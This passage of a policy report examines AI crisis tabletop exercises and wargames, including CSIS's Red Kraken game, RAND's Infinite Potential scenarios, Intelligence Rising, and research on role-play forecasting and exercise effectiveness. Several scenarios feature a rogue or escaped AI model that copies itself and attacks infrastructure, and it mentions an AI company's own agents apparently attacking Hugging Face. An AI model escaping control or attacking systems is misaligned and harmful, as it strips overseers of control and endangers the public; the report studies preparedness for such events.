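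In a cabinet exercise, players assume that lower-level staff can make the necessary phone calls. CISA's first AI tabletop exercise, in June 2024, focused on work at that lower level. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, more than 50 experts from the US government, international government offices and companies met for four hours at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. The companies included Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Palantir. The exercise needed people who knew their own company's procedures, so cabinet roles would have been a distraction.

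The exercise was useful mainly for establishing contacts. Clayton Romans, the CISA official in charge of its partnership with industry, told Axios that it had helped the agency work out whom to contact in the private sector about an AI incident, and had helped companies do the same with the government. Such contacts go out of date quickly, and CISA has since lost many of its staff, so some companies probably have contact details for people who have left.

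*Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a session that the Institute for Security and Technology held on 8 April 2025, alongside a technology symposium run by Johns Hopkins University's international affairs school in Washington. Participants first discussed the institute's research, then received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. Later information pointed to foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and the possibility that China had found a way to build artificial general intelligence. Participants played the Chinese government and American bodies such as the CIA and the State Department.

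It is not clear how many of the players were officials. The symposium brought together people from government, industry, universities and think tanks, but the institute published no list of players and named only one attendee, Peter Huang, without giving his job. The person playing the CIA may never have worked in intelligence. Participants could still learn a good deal from the session, but it is poor evidence of how serving officials would behave. Huang said of the crises in the scenario that there was "nothing in place—no plan, no manual". He was broadly right that there was no federal plan, though one attendee's impression could not establish this.

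Local emergency services need a different kind of exercise. On 30 January 2025 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, held one at the public safety centre of Fairfax County, Virginia. *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* (2025) reports that public safety agencies, federal officials and AI experts discussed how AI could delay emergency responses or shut systems down for long periods. The scenarios used AI tools that were already available. Most players in an exercise have no experience of cabinet meetings, but someone who runs an emergency call centre can say from experience what would happen if thousands of convincing fake calls arrived at once.

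### The House war game

Members of the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China took part in an AI war game on 21 July 2026 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The Homeland Security Committee's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026) describes a bipartisan, closed-door event in which Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, led the members. Staff also played, according to SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack*.

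The scenario begins in the summer of 2027, when a huge Chinese military exercise in effect quarantines Taiwan. American intelligence suspects that Chinese hackers are targeting the ports, railways and airports that US forces would need. The members, playing American officials and advisers, had to decide which networks to defend first, how closely to work with the companies that run them, and whether sending forces would deter China or make the crisis worse.

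An AI agent called Red Kraken played Beijing. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the organisers trained it on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, and it used a second agent to predict American moves. Each side spread a limited number of tokens over ten "attack surfaces". Five were physical, such as ports and freight rail. The other five involved information and AI, such as stolen credentials and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. A side won a surface if it had three more tokens there than its opponent.

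In the first of the game's three moves, the members spread their defences, and Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for three to five days. In the second, the members protected the main transport hubs but left commercial services exposed. Red Kraken attacked the ports again, along with logistics software and the IT services that connect shippers with the government. In the third, it attacked undefended AI software that forecasts demand and schedules cargo, corrupting the information that Americans would use to make decisions.

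The rules probably made some of this inevitable. Suppose each side has 20 tokens (an invented number) to place on the ten surfaces. If the defenders put two on each surface, an attacker who can see them can put five on each of four surfaces and win all four. If the defenders put four on each of five surfaces, the attacker can win the other five with three tokens each. No arrangement of 20 tokens protects all ten, because at least one surface will always have two or fewer. Players can learn from this that they have to choose which losses to accept, but not how likely a Chinese attack is to succeed.

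The trained agent adapted to the members' moves and used methods that resemble past Chinese operations, which is enough to make it a useful opponent. CSIS goes too far in concluding that the game showed how well such an agent can mimic Beijing, because nobody knows what Beijing would have done in the same position.

The public saw little of the exercise. CSIS scheduled half an hour for opening statements and webcast them, according to its *Opening Remarks* (2026). Reporters received a summary of the scenario and then had to leave the room so that members and staff could speak more freely. Afterwards McCaul told Inside Cybersecurity that Taiwan was "ill-prepared", both militarily and in cyber defence, and that the United States should explore including cyber weapons in its military sales to other countries. CSIS published its account of the three moves, but the members' discussions stayed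 private, and the accounts by CSIS and the committee name no participating member except McCaul.

It is hard to tell what the game changed. On 18 November the committee's Republicans proposed legislation on the Homeland Security department's cybersecurity work, and two days later the chairmen of both committees released a report urging federal agencies to remove Chinese open-weight models from their systems, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security. But the chairmen had opened the investigation behind the report in April, three months before the game.

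### What an exercise of Congress's own role would test

Legislators in these games usually play executive officials. This makes sense because the executive makes the dramatic decisions in the first few days, the roles are easy to explain, and a member who has tried to run a crisis may write a better law about it. But in a real emergency, members of Congress would not make operational decisions such as how many defenders to send to the port of Los Angeles. They would have to pass laws, provide money, question officials and absorb secret briefings, and the House game tested none of that directly.

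An exercise about Congress's own work could start on the Monday after the model escapes. The table is an invented design.

| Role | Inject | What members must decide | Sign of a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency statutes | The White House asks for a power to suspend any cloud customer for 72 hours without a warrant | Which limits to set, when the power expires, and which committee handles the bill | After an hour, three committees still claim the bill |
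| Funding | CISA runs out of specialists and asks for $40 million | Whether agencies can move existing money, or need a new law | Nobody knows how long either would take |
| Oversight | The company and the FBI give different dates for the first warning | Whether to call witnesses now or let them finish the response | Four committees summon the same engineer in one week |
| Classified briefing | Party leaders learn that a foreign service may have helped the model escape | Whom they may tell, and what they can say in public | A member contradicts the secret assessment on television |

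The main difficulty with emergency laws is passing them quickly enough. In 2008 the House voted down the first bank rescue bill on 29 September and passed a revised one four days later. That was fast for Congress, but an escaped AI model could make many more copies of itself in that time. An exercise could help members see which powers they would have to grant in advance. It could also include an existing law that expires during the crisis. CSIS notes that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which encourages companies to share information about threats, has depended on repeated short-term extensions.

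The funding inject would require members to respond with only the resources their earlier budgets had funded. Two members from different parties, Don Bacon and James Walkinshaw, argued in 2026 that Congress should restore and expand CISA's capabilities, according to MeriTalk's *Bacon, Walkinshaw Push Congress to Strengthen CISA Amid Rising AI Cyber Threats*. Players could run the exercise twice, first with CISA's actual staff and then with the staff it had in January 2025. If the response went no better with the January 2025 staff, supporters of more funding would need to explain why, though a tabletop can only estimate what extra people would achieve.

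Congress already does some oversight before emergencies. In 2026 a bipartisan group of 35 House members led by Bob Latta asked the national cyber director for a response plan covering federal agencies and industry, according to MLex's *US House lawmakers urge 'federal-industry' response to AI-charged cyber threats*. During an emergency, Congress has to ask hard questions without taking responders away from their work.

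Members of Congress can see classified material because of their office, but their staff need clearances, so a member may leave a secret briefing with nobody to explain basic technical terms, such as a model's weights. Members of the House Committee on Homeland Security have some preparation. The committee says that in May 2026 Anthropic gave them one of the first live demonstrations to Congress of Mythos, its model with strong hacking abilities. The committee has also held a closed-door demonstration of AI models with their safeguards removed.

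This kind of exercise needs different players, because a committee member cannot schedule a vote. Party leaders or their senior staff have to attend, and former officials can play the administration. The scenario has to cover weeks. Organisers would also find it harder to recruit members than for an exercise in which they play cabinet secretaries, because members would be doing their own job in front of the other party, and a failure could appear in a campaign advertisement.

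CSIS also suggests testing draft bills in games against an AI opponent. Players could face the same attack with and without the bill's powers and compare the results, which could expose a badly drafted power before it becomes law. Red Kraken wouldn't suit every bill, because players would learn little about how an escaped model would behave from an agent trained on Chinese operations. The members played against a simulated China the day after OpenAI found that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

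### Choices that change the result

The same scenario can produce very different reports depending on who plays it. In one of RAND's robot insurgency sessions, three of the 11 players were current or former senior officials and the other eight were current or former government staff. In another, 11 of the 12 players were analysts, nine of them junior. The analysts may have known more about AI, but they had much less experience of what a president's advisers can get approved in a meeting.

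The objective of an exercise should determine how senior its participants are. Deputy secretaries know what the president would accept and can order an agency to fix a problem the next day, while duty officers know about practical problems, such as an emergency number that goes to voicemail. Duty officers may keep quiet if both groups attend the same session, so organisers could run the duty officers' session first and include the results in the deputy secretaries' briefing.

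Organisers hide the injects from players to preserve the surprise, and they keep the discussion private so that people will admit ignorance. Neither reason justifies hiding the scenario forever. Axios reported that CISA, as is normal, did not disclose what its 2024 exercise simulated. CISA has since published scenarios from the series, so other organisations can try the same problems with their own staff, and outsiders can judge whether the problems were hard enough.

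An exercise's length affects who attends and how much they can finish. Very senior people will come for two hours, but that is too short to draft an order and have a lawyer challenge it. A bigger group also leaves each person less time to speak. With 50 people in a four-hour exercise, each gets less than five minutes, even if nobody gives a briefing. Splitting into small groups helps, but then the groups no longer hear each other.

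Cyber Europe 2026, at the other extreme, involved more than 5,000 people from governments and industry. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, led the exercise on 10 and 11 June, and it simulated attacks on ports and railways, according to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* (2026). Nobody could organise an exercise that large every year for AI alone. In a paper published by ENISA (2025), the agency's advisory group suggested the cheaper option of adding some AI injects to the next Cyber Europe exercise. Thousands of people would then practise on an AI problem, though only as a small part of a cyber exercise.

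Realism involves a similar compromise. The Fairfax County exercise looked 6 to 12 months ahead, so its players had little reason to dispute the technology. RAND's range of 12 to 18 months allows for more dangerous AI but also for more disagreement. The House game assumed a crisis over Taiwan in 2027, although SC Media points out that US intelligence assesses that China is not planning to invade that year. The game was still useful because the members were practising the defence of transport networks, which could matter in other crises too. It is more important to get the details of the players' own jobs right, since any prosecutor will stop taking a scenario seriously if a court issues a warrant in ten minutes.

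The rule that players must accept the scenario prevents long arguments, but it can keep someone from pointing out a real flaw. Organisers can ask players to write down objections and hand them in at the end. Several similar objections from engineers would be a good reason to change the scenario before the next session.

The hardest choice may be whether to invite AI developers. Without them, the organisers have to guess how a company would behave, and may make it far more helpful or more villainous than a real one. Developers know how long it takes to search their logs and what would break if they switched off a model. They also learn which officials they would have to call in an emergency.

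Officials will not talk freely about seizing a company's servers in front of its representative. In the FlowGPT exercise, ministers had to consider turning against a developer they had funded, and a real developer's presence could easily have stopped that conversation. Companies may also hold back in front of their rivals. One solution is to split the exercise into two parts. Company engineers join the first part to work through detection and shutdown, then leave before officials discuss what to do if the company refuses. Officials would then know what the company can do, but would still have to guess what it would agree to.

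## What AI crisis games have found, and how far the findings can be trusted

One exercise can show a government what is wrong with its plan, but researchers who want a more general result run the same crisis with many groups and look for recurring problems. RAND has done this with AI crises since at least April 2025, on a platform called Infinite Potential. According to Girven, who works on the series, RAND had held 52 games on nine scenarios by October 2025, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, or 13 to 14 people per two-hour game.

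The robot insurgency is one of these scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another, in which American intelligence agencies report that China will spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. An American company then claims to have already reached AGI and asks for government support.

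Cyber Surprise begins when American spies lose access to Chinese networks because a Chinese AI system called LING MAO is repairing the weaknesses they used. Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American banks, manufacturers and telecommunications, and Taiwan's systems fail as a typhoon approaches, according to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about RAND's report.

In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), players dealt with a pandemic that starts with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, while states and other groups race to get similar weapons. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (2026) covers a Chinese influence campaign that exploits Americans' anger about AI and lost jobs and then turns to physical attacks on AI infrastructure.

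| Scenario or topic | Games | Players | Dates | Main finding or subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | 10 to 16 per game, by design | Before mid-October 2025 | Players had to judge technical claims about AGI that they could not check |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 50 in all | Two months from spring 2025 | The preferred response depended on who was behind the attack |
| Cyber Surprise | 6 | Analysts, outside experts and some former senior officials | 2025 | Many players wanted to strike at China's system while they still could |
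| Viral Uplift | 10 | 119 in all | Before April 2026 | Better surveillance for new diseases was the most urgent need |
| Loss of control, across five scenarios | 26 | 10 to 16 per game, by design | June 2025 to February 2026 | What institutions need if technical control, the economy and public trust collapse |
| Societal Warfare | 7 | Former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers | June 2025 to April 2026 | Players could not establish who was responsible in time |
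| Europe | 17 | 10 to 16 per game, by design | October 2025 to February 2026 | What Europe needs to cope with harmful effects of AI |
| Economic and social effects, across two scenarios | 26 | 10 to 16 per game, typically | April 2025 to May 2026 | Job losses could overwhelm retraining and unemployment benefits |

The reports' game counts cannot be added together because the reports overlap. RAND's loss-of-control report draws on Cyber Surprise, which has its own report, and on a scenario called Business and Civil Society. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (2026) also draws on games that used that scenario. The 17 games in RAND's European report were held in Europe or used European scenarios, so they probably include some of the European energy games that are also counted in the loss-of-control report.

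### Problems that recurred

Players in several scenarios did not know what the AI systems they faced could do. In Two Moonshots, they had to judge both China's timetable and the American company's claim. In Cyber Surprise, they lacked reliable information about LING MAO and about the progress of comparable American models. Information about the American models is easier to get, since American officials can test them if the developers allow it.

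This ignorance makes governments depend on developers, which is the best supported of the recurring results. Players in the robot insurgency game pointed out that most AI experts work in the private sector, and that the government would need the owners of affected networks to tell it what the AI was doing. RAND's economic report recommends that governments learn to evaluate advanced models themselves instead of relying on what AI companies tell them. European officials reached a similar conclusion in the FlowGPT exercises that Shamir and colleagues ran. Outside the games, OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for 29 days before it told Australia.

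Slow attribution was another common problem. It mattered most in the robot insurgency, because players' responses depended on who they thought was behind the cyberattack, and a president could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. Smith and colleagues report that players who blamed China regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to move forces to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. Those who blamed terrorists wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, players wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks.

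The players therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. A response plan could use this list directly, because officials could start taking these steps before the investigators finished.

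However, the organisers deliberately withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn, so the players' difficulty in naming the attacker was part of the design. The players' own contribution was to observe that their options excluded one another. The government in the story needs about a week to identify the attacker, roughly as long as OpenAI took to connect its own agents with the Hugging Face attack. This similarity makes the scenario look realistic, but it comes from the writers' choice of interval rather than from anything the players did.

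Missing playbooks came up in almost every report. The robot insurgency players wanted five, for:

- talking to the public;
- arranging international cooperation quickly;
- shutting down vulnerable infrastructure;
- keeping AI research going during a cyberattack, so that defenders could use it;
- deciding what force to use against a new kind of opponent.

In Cyber Surprise, players wanted guidance on protecting infrastructure, managing economic disruption and working with allies.

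RAND's finding is unsurprising, because one of its three research questions asks which playbooks the government needs to write, and the notetakers count even implied requests. They would probably record a few requests even from a group that had a good plan. The content of the requests is more useful than their number. For example, two of the four robot insurgency groups discussed built-in shutdown switches for networked machines, and worried about civil rights and about whether so many manufacturers could be persuaded to install them. Other players noted that many of the robots might come from foreign companies. Anyone drafting a law on shutdown switches will have to deal with these problems.

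The most alarming result is the players' willingness to escalate. In Cyber Surprise, many argued for sabotaging LING MAO or exploiting the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared. Others raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it". In the robot insurgency, players favoured more aggressive responses because they were uncertain about further attacks. Their ideas for fighting the rogue AI ranged from isolating a data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area.

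Real officials might well be more careful than the players. The scenario gave the players a disappearing advantage, which is a strong reason to act fast, and nobody would die if they were wrong. Players who ordered an attack also did not have to face China's response, because RAND fixes the second crisis in advance. But real officials would be under more pressure than people playing a two-hour game, and pressure can make people reckless. The result is a good reason to think about such a crisis in advance, but it is poor evidence of what an American president would do.

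### Where the players disagreed

Players who heard the same briefing sometimes wanted opposite things. These disagreements are often more informative than the agreements, because the scenario alone cannot explain both answers.

The clearest case is Two Moonshots. Some players worried mainly about falling behind China and wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Others worried more about threats to humanity and were willing to trade some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Predd and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to a factual question, whether the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Players who thought so were more willing to bypass the government's normal procedures. Analysts can study that question now, though they may not settle it. A government that has never discussed it will have to argue about it during the crisis.

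Players in Viral Uplift disagreed over whether AI is a "force multiplier" that worsens the existing dangers of biological weapons or a "game changer". They also debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. The two debates are probably connected. If AI mostly helps groups that already have skilled biologists, watching those groups may be enough, but if it lets almost anyone make a weapon, there are too many people to watch.

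In the robot insurgency scenario, some players thought the threat might justify asking civilians to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others objected that vigilantes could wreck equipment the country needed to recover. Two of the four groups discussed public messaging, and neither reached agreement. The other two chose other topics. Four games are too few to show whether half of all governments would neglect the public or whether the two groups that didn't discuss messaging ran out of time.

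In the economic games, players saw that adopting AI quickly to keep up with China could worsen unrest at home, but slowing down could weaken the country's economy and strategic position, and they found no easy way to avoid both risks.

### Games in which players compete

RAND's main series cannot show what happens when one side's decision changes the other's. Intelligence Rising, a game that grew out of work at Oxford and Cambridge, is designed to show this. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours.

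Four teams usually take part, two representing states and two representing technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides how to spend its research effort. Teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others have done, and they can keep some choices secret. The facilitator then decides what happens. Research moves the teams along a set path towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

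The game's three senior facilitators concluded that companies usually race, and that they stress safety to governments but often neglect it internally. Teams tend to form national blocs, and the losing bloc sometimes uses force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Government policy is mostly slow and reactive. Agreements are hard to reach and players often cheat on them, but good outcomes almost always require some coordination. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events in all the games.

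Running the game also changed the facilitators' views. They became more worried about a direct military conflict over AI, and more willing to accept that China might "win" the race, provided an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. A sceptic could argue that these changes reflect the facilitators' own assumptions, since they wrote the game's story and then watched it play out for four years.

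Gruetzemacher and colleagues largely concede this. The facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and wrote the paper, and they acknowledge that they may have steered the stories. They also exchanged lessons as they went along, so their three judgements are not independent. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games and otherwise relied on memory and on reports they had written for some clients. As a partial safeguard, a fourth author who had not run any games led the collection of their views, and each facilitator first wrote down answers alone.

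The players were also an unusual group. Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, which takes a strong interest in AI risk. Most of the others were for companies, think tanks, courses and student groups, and governments are not among the categories named. At least 39 games included someone who worked in AI development or governance or was training to do so. Those players knew the subject, but they had probably already heard many of the arguments about AI races.

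Some findings depend on the rules as well. A game with a research path and victory conditions for each team encourages teams to race. The frequent thefts are slightly stronger evidence, because players could have used their two actions in many other ways. But the rules also tracked each team's "cyber power", which may have prompted players to steal.

RAND also has a competitive game called Tsunami. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (RAND, 2025) describes it as a study of how the arrival of AGI might affect relations between states. Players act as national leaders who have to bring AGI into their societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural problems, so the game covers a longer process than a week of cyberattacks. It may suggest how rivalry could develop, but here too the designers have to decide what AGI can do before anyone can play.

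### What a run of games can prove

All four robot insurgency groups asked for a way to shut down selected machines, which is moderately good evidence that most groups of officials would. If only half of all possible groups would ask for it, the chance that four groups chosen at random would all do so is one in 16, or about 6 per cent. With ten groups, as in Viral Uplift, the chance falls to about one in 1,000.

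The calculation assumes that RAND chose its groups at random, but RAND invited people whose agencies dealt with AI or national security, people who had shown an interest in AI, and people its own experts recommended. This makes sense for a discussion of AI policy but leaves out sceptical or uninformed officials who might be in the room during a crisis. Of the 50 robot insurgency players, 33 were analysts at RAND or elsewhere, and 17 were current or former government principals or staff. Analysts are used to writing recommendations for studies and new capabilities, so it is not surprising that they produced many.

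The organisers also influence the answers during the game. The facilitator leads players through a discussion of courses of action that RAND has prepared. If the options include a military strike, more groups will discuss one. RAND also made small changes to the scenario and the options between the four robot insurgency games, so the sessions are not strictly comparable.

After the games, someone has to turn many hours of talk into a few findings. For the economic report, RAND used an internal AI tool to combine the notes and then reviewed the result for accuracy and completeness. A reviewer can easily check whether a quoted point appears in the notes, but will find it harder to notice that the summary left out a good objection only one player made.

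Even a perfect summary of the games would mostly record players' opinions. Players said they wanted faster attribution, but the games did not show that it would help them handle the crisis better. RAND proposes to test this by giving some future groups the ability to identify the attacker quickly, or a better-protected power grid, and seeing how much it helps. That would be an improvement, especially if RAND assigned groups at random and decided beforehand what counted as a better response. Groups that know the attacker might just escalate sooner.

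Researchers can also check the results with other methods. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) combined observations from five exercises with a literature review and interviews with people in business and civil society. If the people who would do the work describe the same gap as the players, the finding no longer depends on one scenario.

Funding is more likely to affect which crises researchers study than what they conclude. Philanthropic donors helped pay for the robot insurgency games, including Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge and Jaan Tallinn, several of whom also fund work on catastrophic AI risks. The reports on societal warfare and the economy instead list RAND's own resources, which include unrestricted gifts and its investment fund. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings, and nothing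 in the reports suggests otherwise. But a funder who worries about rogue AI will more readily pay for a game about rogue AI than for one about a faulty benefits system, which could leave the country with long lists of needs for the first problem and none for the second.

Girven describes the aim of the series as "not prediction but preparedness". By that standard the games have done reasonably well, because they have produced specific questions that agencies can investigate. But readers will treat a statement such as "players were willing to escalate" as a prediction about governments, and the series has no record of checkable predictions.

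### Role-play against real outcomes

In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand, compared three ways of predicting the outcome of a real conflict. He used six conflicts obscure enough that participants were unlikely to recognise them, including a nurses' pay dispute, a steel company's investment decision and an artists' protest over government support. Everyone read a description of the conflict and chose from the same list of possible decisions.

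One set of participants, mostly students, used their own judgement. The second set were game theorists, who study mathematically how rational opponents should act. The third set acted out the conflict in groups, with each person playing one role. In the nurses' dispute, for example, two people played managers, two played union negotiators and one played a mediator. They met until they agreed or ran out of time.

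| Method | Participants | Forecasts | Correct, averaged over six conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | 290 | 207 | 28% |
| Game theorists | 21 | 99 | 37% |
| Role-play | 933 | 158 | 64% |

Someone choosing at random would have been right about 27 per cent of the time, so unaided judgement was little better than guessing. In the nurses' dispute, 18 of the 22 role-playing groups chose the real outcome. Most of the role-players were students with no special knowledge of the conflict. Role-playing may work better because the players experience the other side's anger and stubbornness, which people reading a description tend to underestimate.

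Green also describes how executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, role-played their competitors before a new market opened. The executives ignored the results because they differed so much from what they believed. A manager later said that the exercise had predicted what happened, "as we were to find out to our cost". One manager's recollection is weak evidence, but it shows how a role-play can be useful when its result is unwelcome.

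The journal published several commentaries, and the most favourable came from J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the University of Pennsylvania. In *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, he argued that the design flaws favoured the game theorists, so their small lead over unaided judgement might not be real. Green had contacted 558 people, but only 21 made predictions, and nine of those skipped some conflicts, perhaps the ones they found hardest. Armstrong also noted that role-play beat the other methods in five of the six conflicts. He was not a neutral judge, however, because he and his colleagues had supplied 119 of the 158 role-play forecasts from earlier research.

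*Role Play Works*, a version of Green's later research, reports that other commentators suggested game theorists might do better on certain types of conflict. Green (2002) replied in *Embroiled in a conflict* that the critics' concerns did not threaten the conclusion. A follow-up by Green (2004), *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, supported the main result, and the game theorists' earlier advantage disappeared. It used eight conflicts, five of them from the earlier work. Game theorists were right 31 per cent of the time, students using their judgement 32 per cent and role-players 62 per cent. This is only partly a new test because most of the conflicts were the same, and much of the evidence still comes from Green and Armstrong, but the difference between role-play and the other methods is large.

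A quicker method may provide some of the same benefit. In *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, a thesis posted online in 2021, Green reports that experts predicted decisions better than chance when they systematically compared a conflict with similar past ones, though not as well as the student role-players did. Planners could make such a comparison in an afternoon for a dispute between a government and a technology company, which has many precedents, but they would find few precedents for an escaped AI model.

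These experiments support a narrower use of games than the one in the AI series. Green's participants chose from a short list, the real outcome was known, and several groups played most of the conflicts. Even under these conditions, role-playing groups were wrong more than a third of the time, so a single game with a dozen officials would be a risky basis for a prediction. Running the game with more groups would help only if they did not all make the same mistake.

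A foresight office could copy Green's design for one step in the running case, in which the FBI telephones a cloud provider on Sunday and asks it to cut off a paying customer without a court order. The provider can comply, wait for its lawyers, demand a promise of compensation or refuse. The office could have 20 groups play the FBI agents, the provider's managers and its lawyers, count how many groups reach each outcome, and keep the figures to compare with the next real request. This would be much cheaper than gathering deputy secretaries, because students could play the roles, as they did successfully in Green's experiments. The method would not predict what the escaped model does next, because all of Green's evidence comes from people playing the roles of other people.

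## Whether exercises improve response: the studies that measured it

Governments run exercises mostly to respond better in real emergencies, though role-play can also help researchers predict what people will decide. Most studies of whether exercises improve response took place in hospitals, ambulance services and health departments, which rehearse often and occasionally face the disaster they rehearsed.

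The evidence has long been thin. Peterson and Perry (1999), in *The impacts of disaster exercises on participants*, noted that researchers widely assumed exercises had many benefits but few studies had confirmed them. Beerens and Tehler (2016), in *Scoping the field of disaster exercise evaluation*, found that researchers seldom studied how to evaluate exercises, and urged those who recommend a method to show their evidence. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, still call the effect of exercises on real emergencies an underdeveloped area of research.

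### Five things to measure

Many evaluators use a model by the American training specialist Donald Kirkpatrick, which has four levels: reactions, learning, behaviour and results. Splitting the levels slightly differently helps when evaluating emergency exercises.

| Measure | Question in the running case | Why a good result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Did the officials find the afternoon useful? | People can enjoy an exercise that taught them nothing |
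| Confidence | Do they feel ready for the company's call? | They may be confident about the wrong procedure |
| Knowledge | Can they say who leads and which legal powers apply? | The person who knows may not be on duty |
| A later exercise | Does the duty officer reach the cloud provider sooner the second time? | The second scenario may be easier |
| A real emergency | Did the escaped model stop running sooner than it would have without the exercise? | Nobody can see the same emergency without the exercise |

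Organisers can measure satisfaction and confidence with a form at the end of the exercise. Measuring knowledge requires questions with agreed answers, which are hard to write when lawyers disagree about who may cut off a server. To measure performance in a later exercise, organisers have to bring busy people back and score them against a standard. To measure performance in a real emergency, they have to wait for one and then compare participants with a similar group that did not take part in the exercise.

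Most studies therefore don't measure later behaviour or results. Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues (2026), in *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness*, found 13 studies from 2016 to 2026, only one of them a randomised trial. Ten measured reactions, ten measured learning and eight scored people's performance during the exercise. Only two measured behaviour afterwards, and three measured results. Some studies measured more than one of these, so the counts overlap.

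### Satisfaction, confidence and knowledge

Participants usually like exercises. After national pandemic tabletop exercises in the Cook Islands and Mongolia, more than 85 per cent of participants agreed that "we are better prepared for a future health emergency", according to *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic*. They may have been right, but they answered before anything had tested their preparedness.

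Satisfaction can also hide a weakness in the exercise. In *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, which covers exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa, participants gave their lowest rating to how well the exercises identified key gaps. That rating matters more than the overall score to an organiser trying to find flaws in a plan.

Confidence can rise after an exercise without a measurable gain in knowledge. *Disaster Preparedness Training for Emergency Medicine Residents Using a Tabletop Exercise* describes a small American study of 18 trainee doctors. Their confidence rose from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale, and everyone who answered the later survey called the tabletop an effective way to teach. But their average score on medical knowledge went from 63 to 64 per cent, a difference well within chance. Only 13 people completed the second survey, so the study could easily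 have missed a modest gain in knowledge. The result still gives organisers a reason to test knowledge as well as ask whether people feel readier, because a duty officer who is confident and wrong may be less likely to look up the procedure than one who is nervous.

Other studies do find that people learn. In *Multi-stakeholder disaster healthcare training as a figurine-based tabletop simulation*, 78 health workers, administrators and community workers in southern India rehearsed disaster response with miniature figures. All three groups scored much higher on a questionnaire afterwards. But they had also attended lectures and scenario walkthroughs, and there was no comparison group, so we can't tell how much the tabletop exercise added.

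Randomised trials solve part of this problem, because chance decides who gets the training. *Facing flood disaster* reports a trial in Selangor, Malaysia, that randomised whole groups, partly to keep trained people from passing what they learned to the comparison group. The training improved knowledge, skill and preparedness. *Effectiveness of a Structured Disaster Management Training Program on Nurses' Disaster Readiness* describes a trial in Taiwan that randomly assigned hospital nurses to their usual education or to an additional 16 hours of disaster training. Researchers can therefore randomise preparedness training, but both trials measured readiness rather than what people did in a flood or an earthquake.

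### How long the learning lasts

What people learn in an exercise fades, and an AI emergency may come years later. The best data on this concern medical procedures that doctors and nurses seldom perform. *Long-term retention assessment after simulation-based-training of pediatric procedural skills* compared emergency doctors at different intervals after they had practised such procedures on simulated children. Performance was 15 per cent lower after half a year and then held steady for a long time, but by four years the trained doctors did no better than doctors without the training.

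The rate of decline varies a lot. *The effectiveness of training in emergency obstetric care* describes a British randomised trial in which staff kept their new knowledge for 12 months, and a smaller study in which the improvement had gone by six months. A review of training in reviving newborn babies, *Effectiveness and sustainability of neonatal resuscitation training programs*, found that about 70 per cent of the studies reporting skills showed a lasting improvement at up to six months, compared with about 55 per cent after more than a year, though only five studies followed people for that long. Skills declined substantially where staff had no refresher courses, mentoring or regular short practice.

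These studies measure what individuals remember, but a government can also lose knowledge when its staff and contacts change. But a written procedure doesn't fade as a manual skill does. An agency that turns a finding into a standing instruction may keep the benefit long after everyone has forgotten the exercise, if someone keeps the instruction up to date.

### Doing better the second time

*Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies* (Schumacher, Senhaji and colleagues, 2022) gives unusually clear figures on repeated exercises. Four Swiss hospital pharmacies each went through two simulated disasters, 4 to 14 months apart. The first was a motorway crash with chemical contamination, and the second was a terrorist attack with nerve gas, gunfire and a bomb. Only each pharmacy's chief pharmacist knew that the second exercise was coming.

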